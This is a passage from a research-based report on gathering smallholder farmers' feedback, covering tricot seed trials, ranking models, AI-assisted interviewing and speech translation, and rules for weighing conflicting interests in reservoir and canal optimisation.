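The recipient's power to act distinguishes successful schemes from failed ones better than cost does, but naming a recipient is not enough. In Uganda, each message went automatically to a pump mechanic, and a district water officer had to close the case. Welle and colleagues found that repairs were more likely when money, spare parts and a mechanic were available and everyone knew who was responsible. In the three schemes they judged fully successful, the organisation that received the reports also did the repairs. Maji Matone is a partial exception, because Daraja passed the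 few reports it received to district engineers and the local media, and most of those problems got fixed.

Whether an outcome can be checked, by contrast, does little to explain which schemes succeeded, since anyone can see whether a pump works in Uganda as well as in Kenya. But someone still has to check and record the result. Ugandan mechanics did not always report their repairs and officials often left cases open, so the true repair rate may have been above 24 per cent. Records can also overstate success. The sugar company's hotline operators marked 91 per cent of complaints as resolved, but only the delivery records could show how much had improved. An automated canal needs a similar record that the staff who close complaints cannot edit, such as a flow reading at the farm gate.

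### When one farmer's complaint costs another water

Helping someone who complained about fertiliser, cheques or pump repairs rarely hurt anyone else, and it often helped the neighbours. This is often not true of complaints about canal water, although everyone downstream gains when a report leads to the repair of a jammed gate or a leaking bank. Casaburi and colleagues point out that some complaints only shift the problem, as when a passenger who asks for an aisle seat displaces someone else.

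In a drought, giving more water to a farmer who complains of receiving too little usually means taking it from others. Suppose ten farms share 80 hours of flow a week, eight hours each, and one farmer complains and gets two hours more. The other nine lose about 13 minutes each. Few of them would notice, and none would find it worthwhile to object. If four more farmers then complained and also got ten hours each, the five who stayed silent would be left with six hours each.

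Software could make this worse. If a scheduling program treated complaints as a sign of need, it would gradually move water towards whoever called most often. Those might be people with free time, a good phone signal or a relative at the irrigation office. No trial has tested this on a canal, but it follows from the arithmetic. An operator could avoid much of this problem by acting directly on reports of faults and sending requests for a larger share to the body that sets the sharing rule. To find out who is short of water, it could ring a random sample of farmers, as the Telangana government did, and include enough farmers from the tail end of the canal.

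## Turning local knowledge into data

A phone call can establish whether water or fertiliser arrived, but it is a poor way to find out what a farmer has noticed over a whole season, such as how a bean copes with hot nights. A model can learn from such observations only if many farmers record them in a comparable form. Plant breeders have tried collecting them this way on a large scale, because a seed that grows well at a research station may fail on an ordinary farm.

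### Three varieties on each farm

In a tricot trial, short for "triadic comparison of technology options", each farmer receives three small packets of seed, chosen at random from a larger pool of varieties. The packets carry no variety names, so a seed's reputation cannot affect the result. The farmer grows all three and reports which did best and which did worst, using a booklet with pictures for people who cannot read. Staff later return to tell the farmer the results and the variety names.

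Ranking avoids the problem of the Rwandan scorecards, on which nearly everyone reported being satisfied, because farmers have to put one of the three seeds last. *The tricot approach* (de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers who helped develop the method, estimates that it has reached about 150,000 plots. Many earlier trials put all the varieties in one shared field. In one case the review describes, farmers visited that field only a few times, judged mostly by what they saw on the final open day, and learned how the seeds really performed only after planting them at home.

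The largest early test ran from 2012 to 2016. Van Etten, de Sousa and colleagues analysed 12,409 plots in *Crop variety management for climate adaptation supported by citizen science* (2019). On each plot, one farmer grew three varieties, or four in Ethiopia. In the table, a fit of 0 means the model predicted the rankings no better than chance, and 1 means it predicted them perfectly.

| Country and crop | Plots | Fit without weather | Fit with weather | Weather measure that changed the rankings |
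|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua, common bean | 842 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Warmest night |
| Ethiopia, durum wheat | 1,090 | 0.39 | 0.49 | Coldest spell of nights |
| India, bread wheat | 10,477 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Gap between day and night temperatures |

India had by far the most plots and the worst fit. Van Etten and colleagues think this is because Indian farmers compared a few similar modern varieties, while the Ethiopian varieties differed visibly. More reports do not help much if the options are nearly the same.

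### From rankings to probabilities

The Plackett-Luce model turns these rankings into predictions. It gives each variety a positive number, its *worth*. A variety's chance of coming first is its worth divided by the total worth of all the varieties in the comparison. The model then removes the winner and applies the same rule to the rest. For three varieties with worths *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance of the order A, B, C is

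*a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) × *b* / (*b* + *c*).

If A, B and C have worths of 5, 3 and 2, A comes first with probability 5/10 and B then beats C with probability 3/5, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.3. The reverse order, C, B, A, has a probability of 2/10 × 3/8, or 0.075. Out of 100 farmers, about 30 should report A, B, C and seven or eight should report C, B, A.

In a real trial the worths are unknown, so a computer searches for the values that make the farmers' rankings most probable. No farmer has to grow every variety. If A usually beats B on some farms and B usually beats C on others, the estimated worths imply that A would usually beat C.

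The model assumes that the odds of farmers ranking one variety above another do not depend on which other varieties are in the trial. This assumption can fail. Suppose half the farmers want an early bean and half want a late one because of when their rain comes, and a trial adds a second early bean almost identical to the first. If all three beans have equal worth, the model predicts that an early bean will be ranked first two-thirds of the time. But the farmers who want a late bean will still rank it first, so an early bean will come first only half the time.

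The basic model also assumes that one set of worths describes everybody. If half the farmers always rank a variety first and the other half always rank it last, the model rates it as middling, though none of the farmers see it that way.

The software accounts for weather by splitting the farmers into groups. It checks whether the worths differ clearly between, say, farms with warm nights and farms with cool ones. If they do, it estimates separate worths for each group and looks for further splits. In Nicaragua it split the farms at a maximum night temperature of 18.7°C. Three varieties that breeders already knew to be heat-tolerant beat the farmers' usual beans on the 341 warmer farms, while the usual beans remained competitive on the 501 cooler ones. This pattern makes biological sense, since other research has found that heat stress in beans starts at about 20°C at night.

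Soil data can be added to a model in the same way. Van Etten and colleagues tried a model with soil type, location, season and planting date, and it predicted slightly worse than a model with only weather. But farmers don't yet know the season's weather when they choose seed. In a stricter test on seasons the model had not seen, perfect knowledge of the weather raised the fit in Nicaragua only from 0.153 to 0.175, and a real forecast would add less.

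### Farm trials against research stations

Nicaragua's official seed catalogue recommended two beans for the study area, but both did worse in the trials than the beans farmers already grew. Van Etten and colleagues instead name two heat-tolerant varieties as the best choices. Yet by their own estimates, averaged over 15 years of weather, the farmers' usual beans were the most likely to perform best, with a 13.0 per cent chance against 12.5 per cent for the better of the heat-tolerant varieties.

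The gains over official advice were moderate. The trial-based recommendation for a given place beat the best official choice with a probability of 0.58 to 0.60 in Nicaragua, 0.59 to 0.65 in Ethiopia and 0.51 to 0.62 in India. A probability of 0.5 would mean no advantage.

De Sousa, van Etten and colleagues (2021) make a more direct comparison in *Data-driven decentralized breeding increases prediction accuracy in a challenging crop production environment*. They grew 400 types of durum wheat at two Ethiopian research stations, then used the results and the plants' DNA to predict how 41 of them would perform on 1,165 farms. A second model was trained on data from the farms, along with DNA and night temperatures, and was tested on seasons excluded from its training data.

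They measured accuracy with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of varieties that a model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A model with a tau of 0.251 therefore ordered about 63 per cent of pairs correctly.

| Prediction | Station model | Farm model |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers' overall judgement | 0.141 (57% of pairs right) | 0.251 (63%) |
| Grain yield | 0.046 (52%) | 0.109 (55%) |

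De Sousa and colleagues describe this as up to a doubling of accuracy. That is true of tau, but the share of pairs rose only from 52 to 55 per cent. The gain in predicting yield was also uneven. In the second season, which had more than half of the farms, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.076 and 0.078. The farm model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of plots it was tested on. That is also the practical reason to use it, since some farms were colder than either station.

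Sixty farmers visited the stations and scored the wheat there, and their scores predicted yield better than the stations' own yield measurements did. De Sousa and colleagues suggest that the farmers noticed traits linked to a good harvest that the yield measurements did not capture. *Genomics-driven breeding for local adaptation of durum wheat* likewise found that adding farmers' scores can improve DNA-based yield predictions.

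A single farmer's ranking is not very reliable. In Honduras, farmers' rankings were accurate enough in aggregate when compared with breeders' assessments, but only with large numbers of farmers. The 2024 review recommends about 150 farms for a trial of 12 varieties. It also reports that a tricot trial in Rwanda cost 27 per cent less than a conventional one for the same amount of information. Better information did not lead more farmers to change their seed, however. Three years after trials in Central America, about a fifth of participants were still growing one of the new varieties, whether they had taken part in tricot or group trials.

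On a canal, the method would suit choices that each farm makes for itself, such as which crop to plant in a dry year. It would not suit choosing a water rotation, because a farmer cannot try three rotations side by side and each one changes the neighbours' supply. Farmers also have no reason to lie about which bean grew best, but they may get more water by exaggerating a shortage. These limits are inferences from how the trials work.

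### Letting farmers explain

A ranking shows which seed a farmer prefers but not why. In Tanzania, fieldworkers for the NDIZI project used smartphones to record 900 farmers in tricot trials talking about their crops, according to the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Farmers speak, NDIZI listens*. AI software transcribed and analysed nearly 100,000 words of Swahili. Farmers mentioned things that breeders' standard lists tend to leave out, such as digestibility and storage. Flatulence came up repeatedly, especially among women who cooked for their households.

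This is the project's own account, and 100,000 words is only about 110 per farmer. Still, a breeder would probably not put flatulence on a questionnaire unprompted. A canal operator might similarly learn of a reason for missing an irrigation turn that no engineer had thought to list.

Farm Radio International reports that one Ugandan station may receive around 17,000 voice recordings in two days for a single episode, which would take its staff weeks or months to process. *Applying large language models to extract information from crop trait prioritization studies* found that language models could accurately pick out the crop traits people mentioned in written answers, and save time and money.

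Language models can also conduct interviews. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or a small language model running on a local computer. The interviews took about the same time, but the model asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65 per cent more text from the students. The extra text did not necessarily contain more knowledge, and the result may not apply to farmers, because the students were presumably fast typists and comfortable with chatbots.

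*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) describes a larger experiment, a web survey of 1,800 American adults in which an AI asked some respondents follow-up questions and sorted their answers into categories on the spot. The 2026 journal version reports that answers were more detailed and informative, but that people's experience of the survey was slightly worse. The AI also sometimes assigned a category that did not apply, partly because people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. If a program asks a farmer, "So the problem is the upper gate?", a polite yes could become a false record of a faulty gate. An open question such as "Where does the water stop?" avoids suggesting an answer.

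Speech adds further sources of error. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, found transcription errors, weak detection of emotion and follow-up questions of uneven quality. The review, written mostly by staff of an AI interviewing company, also concluded that these interviewers already did better than older automated phone surveys.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes how services built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar handle a spoken question. A Kenyan farmer asks in Swahili when to plant beans. One model transcribes the question, another translates it into English, and a language model writes an answer. The software then translates the answer back into Swahili and reads it aloud. The farmer hears it five to eight seconds later.

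An error at one step carries over to the next. If transcription and translation each independently preserved the meaning nine times out of ten, about 81 per cent of questions would reach the language model intact. The share would be lower for languages with little recorded speech or no standard spelling.

The main remedy developers have tried is training on local recordings. The NDIZI team retrained OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on more than 5,000 field recordings and reports that its Swahili transcripts improved substantially. Speakers can also help to build language tools. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) describe a project in which people without formal training contributed to translation systems for over 30 African languages.

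### Who goes unheard

Transcribing calls only helps if people take them. In rural Pakistan, *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* compared human callers with recorded robocalls in a survey of 12,017 people whom two charities had helped. Robocalls were 57 per cent less likely to be answered and 91 per cent less likely to lead to a completed interview. People said they distrusted automated calls, were busy or did not want to use up phone credit.

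Using a recording of a woman's voice raised the low rate of consent somewhat, but using human callers raised it much more. Current AI systems may do better than robocalls because they can hold a conversation, though a more fluent voice would not necessarily remove people's distrust. Farmers without phones can be reached in person, which worked in the tricot trials, where staff visited them and collected their rankings.

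Surveys of AI services can miss the same people. Collis and colleagues report high satisfaction among more than 800 farmers who used the services in Kenya and Bihar. But 30 per cent of these farmers had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification, a far larger share than among smallholders generally. A third did not find the information easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to have trouble.

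Women may take part and still have little influence. In group trials, younger people and women often hesitate to contradict senior men. The 2024 tricot review reports that women spoke more freely when each farmer had a separate trial, although this is based on observations by the projects' social scientists, not on an experiment. In the NDIZI interviews, women used fewer words than men on average but mentioned a similar variety of crop traits. Software that judged interviews by their length would therefore underrate the women's interviews.

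Pooling all farmers' rankings can hide women's preferences. *Citizen science informs demand-driven breeding of opportunity crops* analysed trials of 14 varieties of amaranth, a leafy vegetable, with 2,063 farmers in Benin, Mali and Tanzania. Groups that differed by gender, age and how commercially they farmed preferred different varieties. Estimating each group's preferences separately keeps these differences visible, but it does not determine which group's preferences should take priority.

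Characteristics other than gender are sometimes more useful for grouping farmers. *Market intelligence to understand groundnut preferences among Tanzanian farmers*, from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, grouped 1,805 farmers in groundnut trials by their role in production, market access and experience. Their feedback led to the release of two new varieties.

Separate results for women are useful only if they reach someone with the power to act on them. In Nigeria, farmers' cassava trials include men, women and young people, and the committee that approves new varieties is adopting the method, according to *Gender-inclusive consumer studies improve cassava breeding in Nigeria*. An irrigation agency could require results from women and tail-end farmers before it approves a new schedule. The Bangladeshi well meetings went further by giving women and the poor a veto, a procedure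 that has experimental support.

### Summaries and textbook advice

Suppose eleven farmers on a canal say deliveries are fine, and the twelfth says the bank leaks after midnight. "Most farmers are satisfied" is an accurate summary, but it leaves out the only reported problem that needs repair. Averaging answers works well for preferences, because individual errors tend to cancel out, but it works badly for facts that only one person can see.

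Language models that summarise interviews can lose such details. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that summaries "may omit, reorganize, or alter details" and recommends checking them wherever possible. Its respondents mostly found the AI interviewer clear and convenient, though about a fifth complained of repetitive questions. The paper also advises against relying on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics, and accusations of water theft on a canal are surely among these.

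One way to check a summary is to show it to the people it describes. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in Britain discussed political questions in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted a statement for the whole group, which it revised after the group criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the successful statements incorporated dissenters' criticisms as well as the majority's view.

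Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, so drafting is unlikely to be the main obstacle now. A canal is a harder setting because people could lose water, and a farmer may not want to criticise a statement that a powerful neighbour supports. A round of criticism would also not restore a fact that participants did not know was missing. An operator could guard against that by keeping every reported fault in a separate list that no summary replaces, though this suggestion does not come from the experiment.

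A model can also override local practice with general advice. According to IFPRI's *Generative AI powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, developers of a voice assistant for farmers who speak Telugu, a language of southern India, found that general language models often lacked the specific knowledge needed. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a chosen collection of documents and the model bases its answer on the results. Most of the services that Collis and colleagues describe work this way, but incomplete or irrelevant information was still the main reason farmers gave for not recommending them.

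Retrieved advice is only as local as the documents it comes from. A system that looked up beans in Nicaragua's catalogue would have accurately retrieved recommendations for varieties that did worse than the farmers' own. Adding results from local trials would correct this error, as van Etten and colleagues' comparison shows, but it would not help farmers who cannot afford the recommended seed. Half of the farmers in Kenya and Bihar who had not followed the advice gave lack of money or supplies as the reason.

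### When a report and a sensor disagree

Farmers can also be wrong, as those in Mozambique were about how much water young crops need. A canal operator might therefore want to reject any report that a sensor contradicts.

The Ethiopian wheat trials show the risk of keeping only the local judgements that match measurements. Technicians weighed the grain from the plots, so the researchers could compare each farmer's score with the measured yield. If they had discarded the scores that didn't match, they would have lost much of the information that made the farmers' scores better predictors than yield itself.

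Sensors can also help to explain a farmer's report. *What are the prospects for citizen science in agriculture?* describes small devices that recorded temperatures in trial fields. When a farmer accurately ranks a wheat low, a breeder can use the temperature record to tell whether the variety was poor or the field had unusually cold nights.

On a canal, how much a sensor reading should count against a report depends on where the sensor is. Suppose water fails to reach a certain tail-end farm one night in ten. The farmer reports 80 per cent of real failures and also, by mistake, reports a failure on 10 per cent of good nights. After a report, the probability of a real failure is

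(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47 per cent.

The operator then checks a sensor, which shows normal flow. Assume it does so on 95 per cent of nights without a failure. If the sensor is at the farm's own gate and shows normal flow in only 5 per cent of failures, the probability of a failure drops to about 4 per cent. If it is a kilometre upstream, water can pass it and then leak away or end up in someone else's field, so suppose it shows normal flow in half of all failures. The probability is then 32 per cent, which is high enough to justify sending someone to look.

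A second report from an equally reliable neighbour who saw the problem independently would raise the probability in the upstream case to 79 per cent. It would add less if the two farmers had talked first.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that a system should record the place and time of each report, what the nearest sensor could have detected there, and what an inspector found. Inspecting some reports at random would also show how often people exaggerate. If no sensor could have detected the problem, the system should mark the report as untested, not false. If inspectors keep confirming one farmer's reports while the sensor shows normal flow, the operator should check the sensor and the stretch of canal below it.

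## Weighing conflicting interests in an optimising system

Stakeholders' needs can conflict even when everyone reports them accurately. A farmer at the end of a canal may need water in July, while a town wants a full reservoir in September. Optimising software resolves such conflicts by calculation, but people first have to decide what it should optimise for.

### How a reservoir optimiser works

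The software starts from a *state*, which describes the system at the moment of decision, and chooses an *action*. For a reservoir, the state might be the stored volume and the month, and the action is how much to release. The next state follows from a mass balance:

next volume = current volume + net inflow − release.

Net inflow is the water that arrives minus losses such as evaporation. A reservoir that starts the month with 500 million cubic metres, has a net inflow of 80 million and releases 120 million ends the month with 460 million. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible state. The software tests policies by simulating them over a long period.

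Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, model the Nile in this way. The state is the month and the amount of water stored behind each of four dams. Each month, the policy sets how much water each dam releases, and a run lasts 20 years, or 240 decisions. The model scores the result on four objectives: the irrigation shortfall in Egypt, the shortfall in Sudan, how often Egypt's High Aswan Dam is full enough to generate power, and the electricity generated by Ethiopia's new dam upstream.

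If one policy matches another on three of these objectives and beats it on the fourth, nobody has a reason to choose the worse policy, so the software discards it. The remaining policies are Pareto-efficient. Switching from one of them to another always worsens at least one objective, and the software has no basis for choosing among them until somebody provides it.

A canal optimiser works similarly, with flows and crop needs in its state and gate settings as its actions. The Chhattisgarh schedule covered rice fields below the Pindrawan Tank reservoir, and Bhaduri reports that it eliminated groundwater pumping in some areas. The schedule came from linear programming, which optimises one quantity, so every other concern had to enter as a fixed limit. That is less of a problem when a plan mainly cuts waste than when it rations scarce water.

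### Learning against older search

The established method for such problems is evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search, or EMODPS. It simulates many candidate release rules, keeps the ones that no other rule beats, and varies and recombines them. Reinforcement learning instead improves a policy by trial and error, using a reward after each action.

Osika and colleagues compared EMODPS with three learning methods on the Nile model. Their main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a set of plans matches or beats, measured from a fixed poor result. With two objectives and a fixed result of zero on both, a single plan that scores 0.6 and 0.5 has a hypervolume of 0.3.

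| Method | Hypervolume relative to EMODPS | Average number of plans found |
|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 327 |
| GPI-LS (learning) | 68% | 41 |
| PCN (learning) | 10% | 51 |
| CAPQL (learning) | 1% | 9 |

The study's text reports 10 to 11 per cent for CAPQL, but the raw numbers give 1 per cent. The methods also received unequal amounts of training. The learners trained for 200,000 simulated months, while EMODPS ran 20,000 evaluations, which would total 4.8 million simulated months, or 24 times as many, if each covered the full 20 years. Osika and colleagues chose both amounts because the results had stopped improving, so more training might not have helped.

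The follow-up *MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) added the Susquehanna river in the eastern United States, with six objectives and a decision every four hours. Most of the learning methods again did worse than EMODPS, especially when there were more objectives.

Other comparisons favour reinforcement learning. *Multiobjective Hydropower Reservoir Operation Optimization with Transformer-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its method adapted better than two widely used evolutionary algorithms, NSGA-III and MOEA/D. Neither is EMODPS, so this finding does not contradict the EMODPS results. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence* (Fu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports an 8.8 per cent gain in final performance, but it compared its method only with other learning methods, on an artificial grid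 of reservoirs.

In these studies, the researchers chose what to optimise, rather than the people who depend on the water. The Nile objectives build on earlier research and cover three governments in a basin of ten countries. The Nile study combines the shortfall for Egypt's farmers into one national figure, so a plan can score well even if the last canal in the delta runs dry. In the artificial grid, the researchers also fixed the weights.

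*MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) comes closer to using feedback. Its system has four objectives (safety, supply, ecology and efficiency). A language model processes weather forecasts, regulations and stakeholder preferences as text, then adjusts how the reservoirs coordinate. People can therefore influence the plan without knowing any mathematics, but a fisherman whose letter the model misinterpreted would have no easy way to find out.

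### What weights cannot find

The simplest way to choose a plan is to multiply each objective by a weight and add up the results. Suppose three plans give the head end and the tail end scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If the head end has weight *w* and the tail end has 1 − *w*, the plans' totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the compromise never scores highest. Requiring a minimum of 0.4 for each group would select it, because each of the other plans gives one group 0.

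The software misses the compromise even though it is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other plan would serve one interest better without serving another worse. Weighted sums find only plans on the outer edge of the graph. The straight line between the two extreme plans passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the compromise lies just inside that line, so no choice of weights will select it.

One defence of weights is that the canal could alternate between the extremes and give each group an average of 0.5, which is higher than 0.45. This works if the scores measure hours of water in alternate weeks and the soil stays moist in between, but not if each score measures a season's harvest, because families need food every year.

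A small change in the weights can also reverse the allocation. Lowering *w* from 0.51 to 0.49 moves the whole supply from the head end to the tail end. A committee that makes a small concession on the weights could therefore cause a much larger change than anyone intended.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) says that engineers usually set weights by guessing, running the software and adjusting the weights until its behaviour seems acceptable. The paper calls this "semi-blind", because doubling the weight on electricity need not double the electricity produced, and engineers may miss better plans. They also have to guess what a government or a farmers' association would want. A single combined score also makes decisions hard to explain. A farmer who asks why the gate stayed shut learns little from hearing that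 opening it would have lowered the score by 3.451.

Keeping the objectives separate allows a better answer, for example that opening the gate would have saved two tail-end fields but left the town a day short of water. If people later change their minds, the operator can switch to another plan in the set without retraining the software.

### Sums, guarantees, the worst-off and vetoes

Suppose a canal's current rotation scores 0.70 for the head end and 0.25 for the tail end. The software proposes four Pareto-efficient plans.

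| Plan | Head end | Tail end | Total | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.10 | Highest total, with equal weights |
| B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 | Either group can veto a loss |
| C | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.02 | At least 0.40 each, then highest total |
| D | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.94 | Best score for the worst-off group |

One argument for choosing the plan with the highest total is that a larger harvest leaves more to share. If farmers at the head end paid those at the tail end for their loss, both groups could be better off under plan A than under any other. But this depends on the payment being made, and in Nepal the authorities did not even collect water fees uniformly, so a promise to compensate the tail end later would deserve some suspicion.

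A guarantee is easier for farmers to check, since a farmer promised four hours can count them. It suits needs with a threshold, such as drinking water or keeping an orchard alive. A presentation on California's COEQWAL project, published by the water-modelling forum CWEMF (2025), describes thresholds as a way to turn model outputs into real outcomes and to set priorities during scarcity. However, a bad drought can make the guarantees impossible to meet. If the canal can deliver a combined score of only 0.7, it cannot give 0.4 to both groups, so the rule must also specify how to cut the guarantees.

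Maximising the score of the worst-off group needs no threshold and still works in a drought. The best argument for it is that people with the least water usually have the most to lose from a further cut. However, it can impose a large loss on one group for a small gain to another. Moving from plan C to plan D lowers the head end's score by 0.12 and raises the tail end's by only 0.04. If one farm had soil so sandy that even a lot of water barely helped, this rule could keep sending water there.

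A veto lets each group block a plan that would make it worse off, regardless of the total. Here the head end would block C and D and the tail end would block A, leaving only B, which no set of weights would have selected. But B leaves the tail end with 0.30, because the veto also protects the head end's existing advantage. As with the wells in Bangladesh, the result would change if disagreement closed the canal and left everyone with nothing, because both groups would prefer any of the four plans to that.

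For a canal, it seems most defensible to guarantee a minimum supply and divide the remaining water by some other rule. The guarantee protects farmers at the tail end without letting them block every change, and farmers can see whether the operator has kept it. This is a judgement, since no trial has compared the rules on a working canal.

### Whether gains can be compared

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) identifies which rule for combining people's scores suits which kind of comparison between them. Adding up scores requires that one person's gain can be compared with another's, so that 0.1 means the same to everybody. Helping the worst-off requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. If neither comparison is possible, the system can still multiply everyone's gains from a fixed starting point.

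Multiplication works because changing one person's units changes every plan's product by the same factor. In the table, the products are about 0.14, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.22, so plan C ranks first. If the tail end's harvest were measured in kilograms instead of tonnes, all four products would be a thousand times larger and C would still rank first. In a sum, the same change would give the tail end's harvest a thousand times more weight, which could change the ranking.

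Shilov and colleagues argue that irrigation belongs in this category, because crops, soils and rainfall make the value of water hard to compare across farms. They raise each farmer's gain to a power equal to that farmer's water right. If farmer *i* has right *cᵢ* and turns each unit of water *xᵢ* into *qᵢ* of benefit, the software maximises the product of all the terms (*qᵢxᵢ*) raised to the power *cᵢ*. The *q*s only multiply the whole product by a constant and drop out. With a total supply *X*, the best plan gives each farmer

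*xᵢ* = *X* × *cᵢ* / (sum of all rights).

Two farmers with rights of 3 and 1 would share 80 hours as 60 and 20. Many places already divide water in proportion to rights, and the derivation shows that the operator can do so without knowing how productive each farm is. It does not show that the rights are fair, because it takes them as given and uses them as the exponents that determine the shares. It also assumes that benefit rises in proportion to water, which is false for a crop that dies if it gets less than a certain amount.

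Another option is to add fairness as an objective. *Operationalizing equity in multipurpose water systems* (Yang, Giuliani and Castelletti, 2023) tests this on Lake Como in northern Italy, whose operator mainly balances flood control and irrigation. The study also scores recreation and the river's ecosystem. Its equity index is the standard deviation of the four scores divided by their average, so a lower number means a more even result.

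| What the software optimised | Plans scoring above 0.85 on all four | Share of plans found |
|---|---|---|
| Floods and irrigation | 0 | 0% |
| Floods, irrigation and equity | 47 | 15.8% |
| All four purposes | 30 | 4.3% |
| All four purposes and equity | 49 | 6.1% |

Adding an equity index to the two traditional objectives produced more compromises than listing all four purposes separately. The index needs to be used with care, because a plan that scores 0.5 on all four purposes is perfectly even but worse for everyone than one that scores 0.9 on three and 0.8 on the fourth.

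The result also depends on how each score is scaled. In an example from Yang and colleagues, flood control and the ecosystem both score 0.85. If the possible range is 0.7 to 1.0 for flood control and 0.6 to 0.9 for the ecosystem, that score is halfway up the first range and five-sixths of the way up the second. Rescaling the scores to account for this moved the preferred plans towards flood control and away from the ecosystem. The researchers chose the scales themselves to test this effect, and they recommend that stakeholders help to set them. Their index also compares purposes rather than people. It gives irrigation a single score, so it cannot show whether farms at the far end of a canal are left dry.

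### When users exaggerate

Once people know how their answers affect the plan, some will adjust those answers. Say five users want the tail end to receive 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the water. The mean and the median (the middle answer) are both 50. If the last user says 100 instead of 70, the mean rises to 56 but the median stays at 50.

Under the mean, the user who wants 30 then has a reason to say 0, which brings the result back to 50. The operator gets the original answer but no longer knows what those two users wanted. Under the median, exaggerating does not change the result. The user who wants 70 could move it only by answering below 50, which would lower it.

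In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin set out the conditions under which users cannot gain by lying under rules of this kind. The options must fall on a single line, and each user must have one favourite point and like the result less the further it moves from that point in either direction. The operator may also add fixed votes. With four fixed votes at 60, the middle of the nine answers in this example becomes 60, and users still cannot gain by lying. However, whoever sets the fixed votes has a great deal of power.

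Users who cannot manipulate the median by answering falsely can still do so by registering false voters. If the user who wants 70 registers two relatives who also say 70, the median of the seven answers is 60. The median also ignores how much people care, so three farmers with a mild preference for 30 would outvote two who will lose their crops without 70.

The protection fails when preferences on one question depend on the answer to another. For example, suppose three users of a reservoir holding 100 units of water vote on how much to save for next year and on the tail end's share of the rest. One wants to save 10 units and give the tail end 40 per cent, and another wants to save 30 units and give it 60 per cent. The third wants an equal split, but above all wants the tail end to get the 50 units its crop needs, so her honest answer is to save nothing and give it 50 per cent.

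The medians are then 50 per cent and 10 units, so the tail end gets half of 90, or 45 units, and its crop fails. If she says 56 per cent instead, the tail end gets just over 50 units and the crop survives. She therefore gets a better result by lying when the median is taken separately on each question.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI methods for designing social rules. It notes that under ranked voting, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless the rule has another serious defect, such as one voter who always decides the outcome or a restricted set of options. Payments can remove this incentive in some cases. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three farmers bid 9, 7 and 4 for an extra hour of water, the first pays 7 and would have gained nothing by bidding less. But poor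 farmers might lose every auction, however badly they needed the water.

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people may also change their behaviour to influence a system if they know it will learn from them. A farmer could order too much water for a season so that the software learns to expect high demand. Measuring crop area and flow at the farm gate would limit this, but it would not show what people think is fair. For a single question, such as the tail end's share in a dry year, taking the median answer is a good rule. For a whole plan, the operator should probably expect some exaggeration and check the claims that matter most.

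### A learned allocator with human players

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could learn a sharing rule that keeps people cooperating. Four players shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, a rule divided units among them, and each player decided how much to keep as earnings and how much to return. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could never exceed 200, and an empty pool ended the game.

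If the rule gives each player 50 units and everyone returns about 36, the pool refills and each keeps about 14. A selfish player can keep all 50, but if everyone does, the pool is empty after one round.

Koster and colleagues compared three simple rules. The equal rule gave everyone the same. The proportional rule divided the pool according to what each player had returned in the previous round. The mixed rule averaged the two. For a pool of size *R*, player *i* received

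*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (player *i*'s last return / everyone's last returns),

with *w* equal to 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively.

The researchers recorded several hundred games with people and built neural networks that imitated the players. They then trained the learned allocator on these virtual players to maximise the group's total earnings. In the first experiment, 160 new groups of four people played up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule.

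| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Players still active at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All four |
| Mixed | 30% | All four |
| Proportional | 60% | Never all four |
| Learned | 65% | All four in more than half of these games |

Free riders ruined the games in which every player received an equal share. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing afterwards, and so could never return anything. The learned allocator produced about two and a half times the earnings of the proportional rule, with less inequality. It shared more equally when the pool was full and became stricter when the pool was low. If players returned little, it cut them off for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer.

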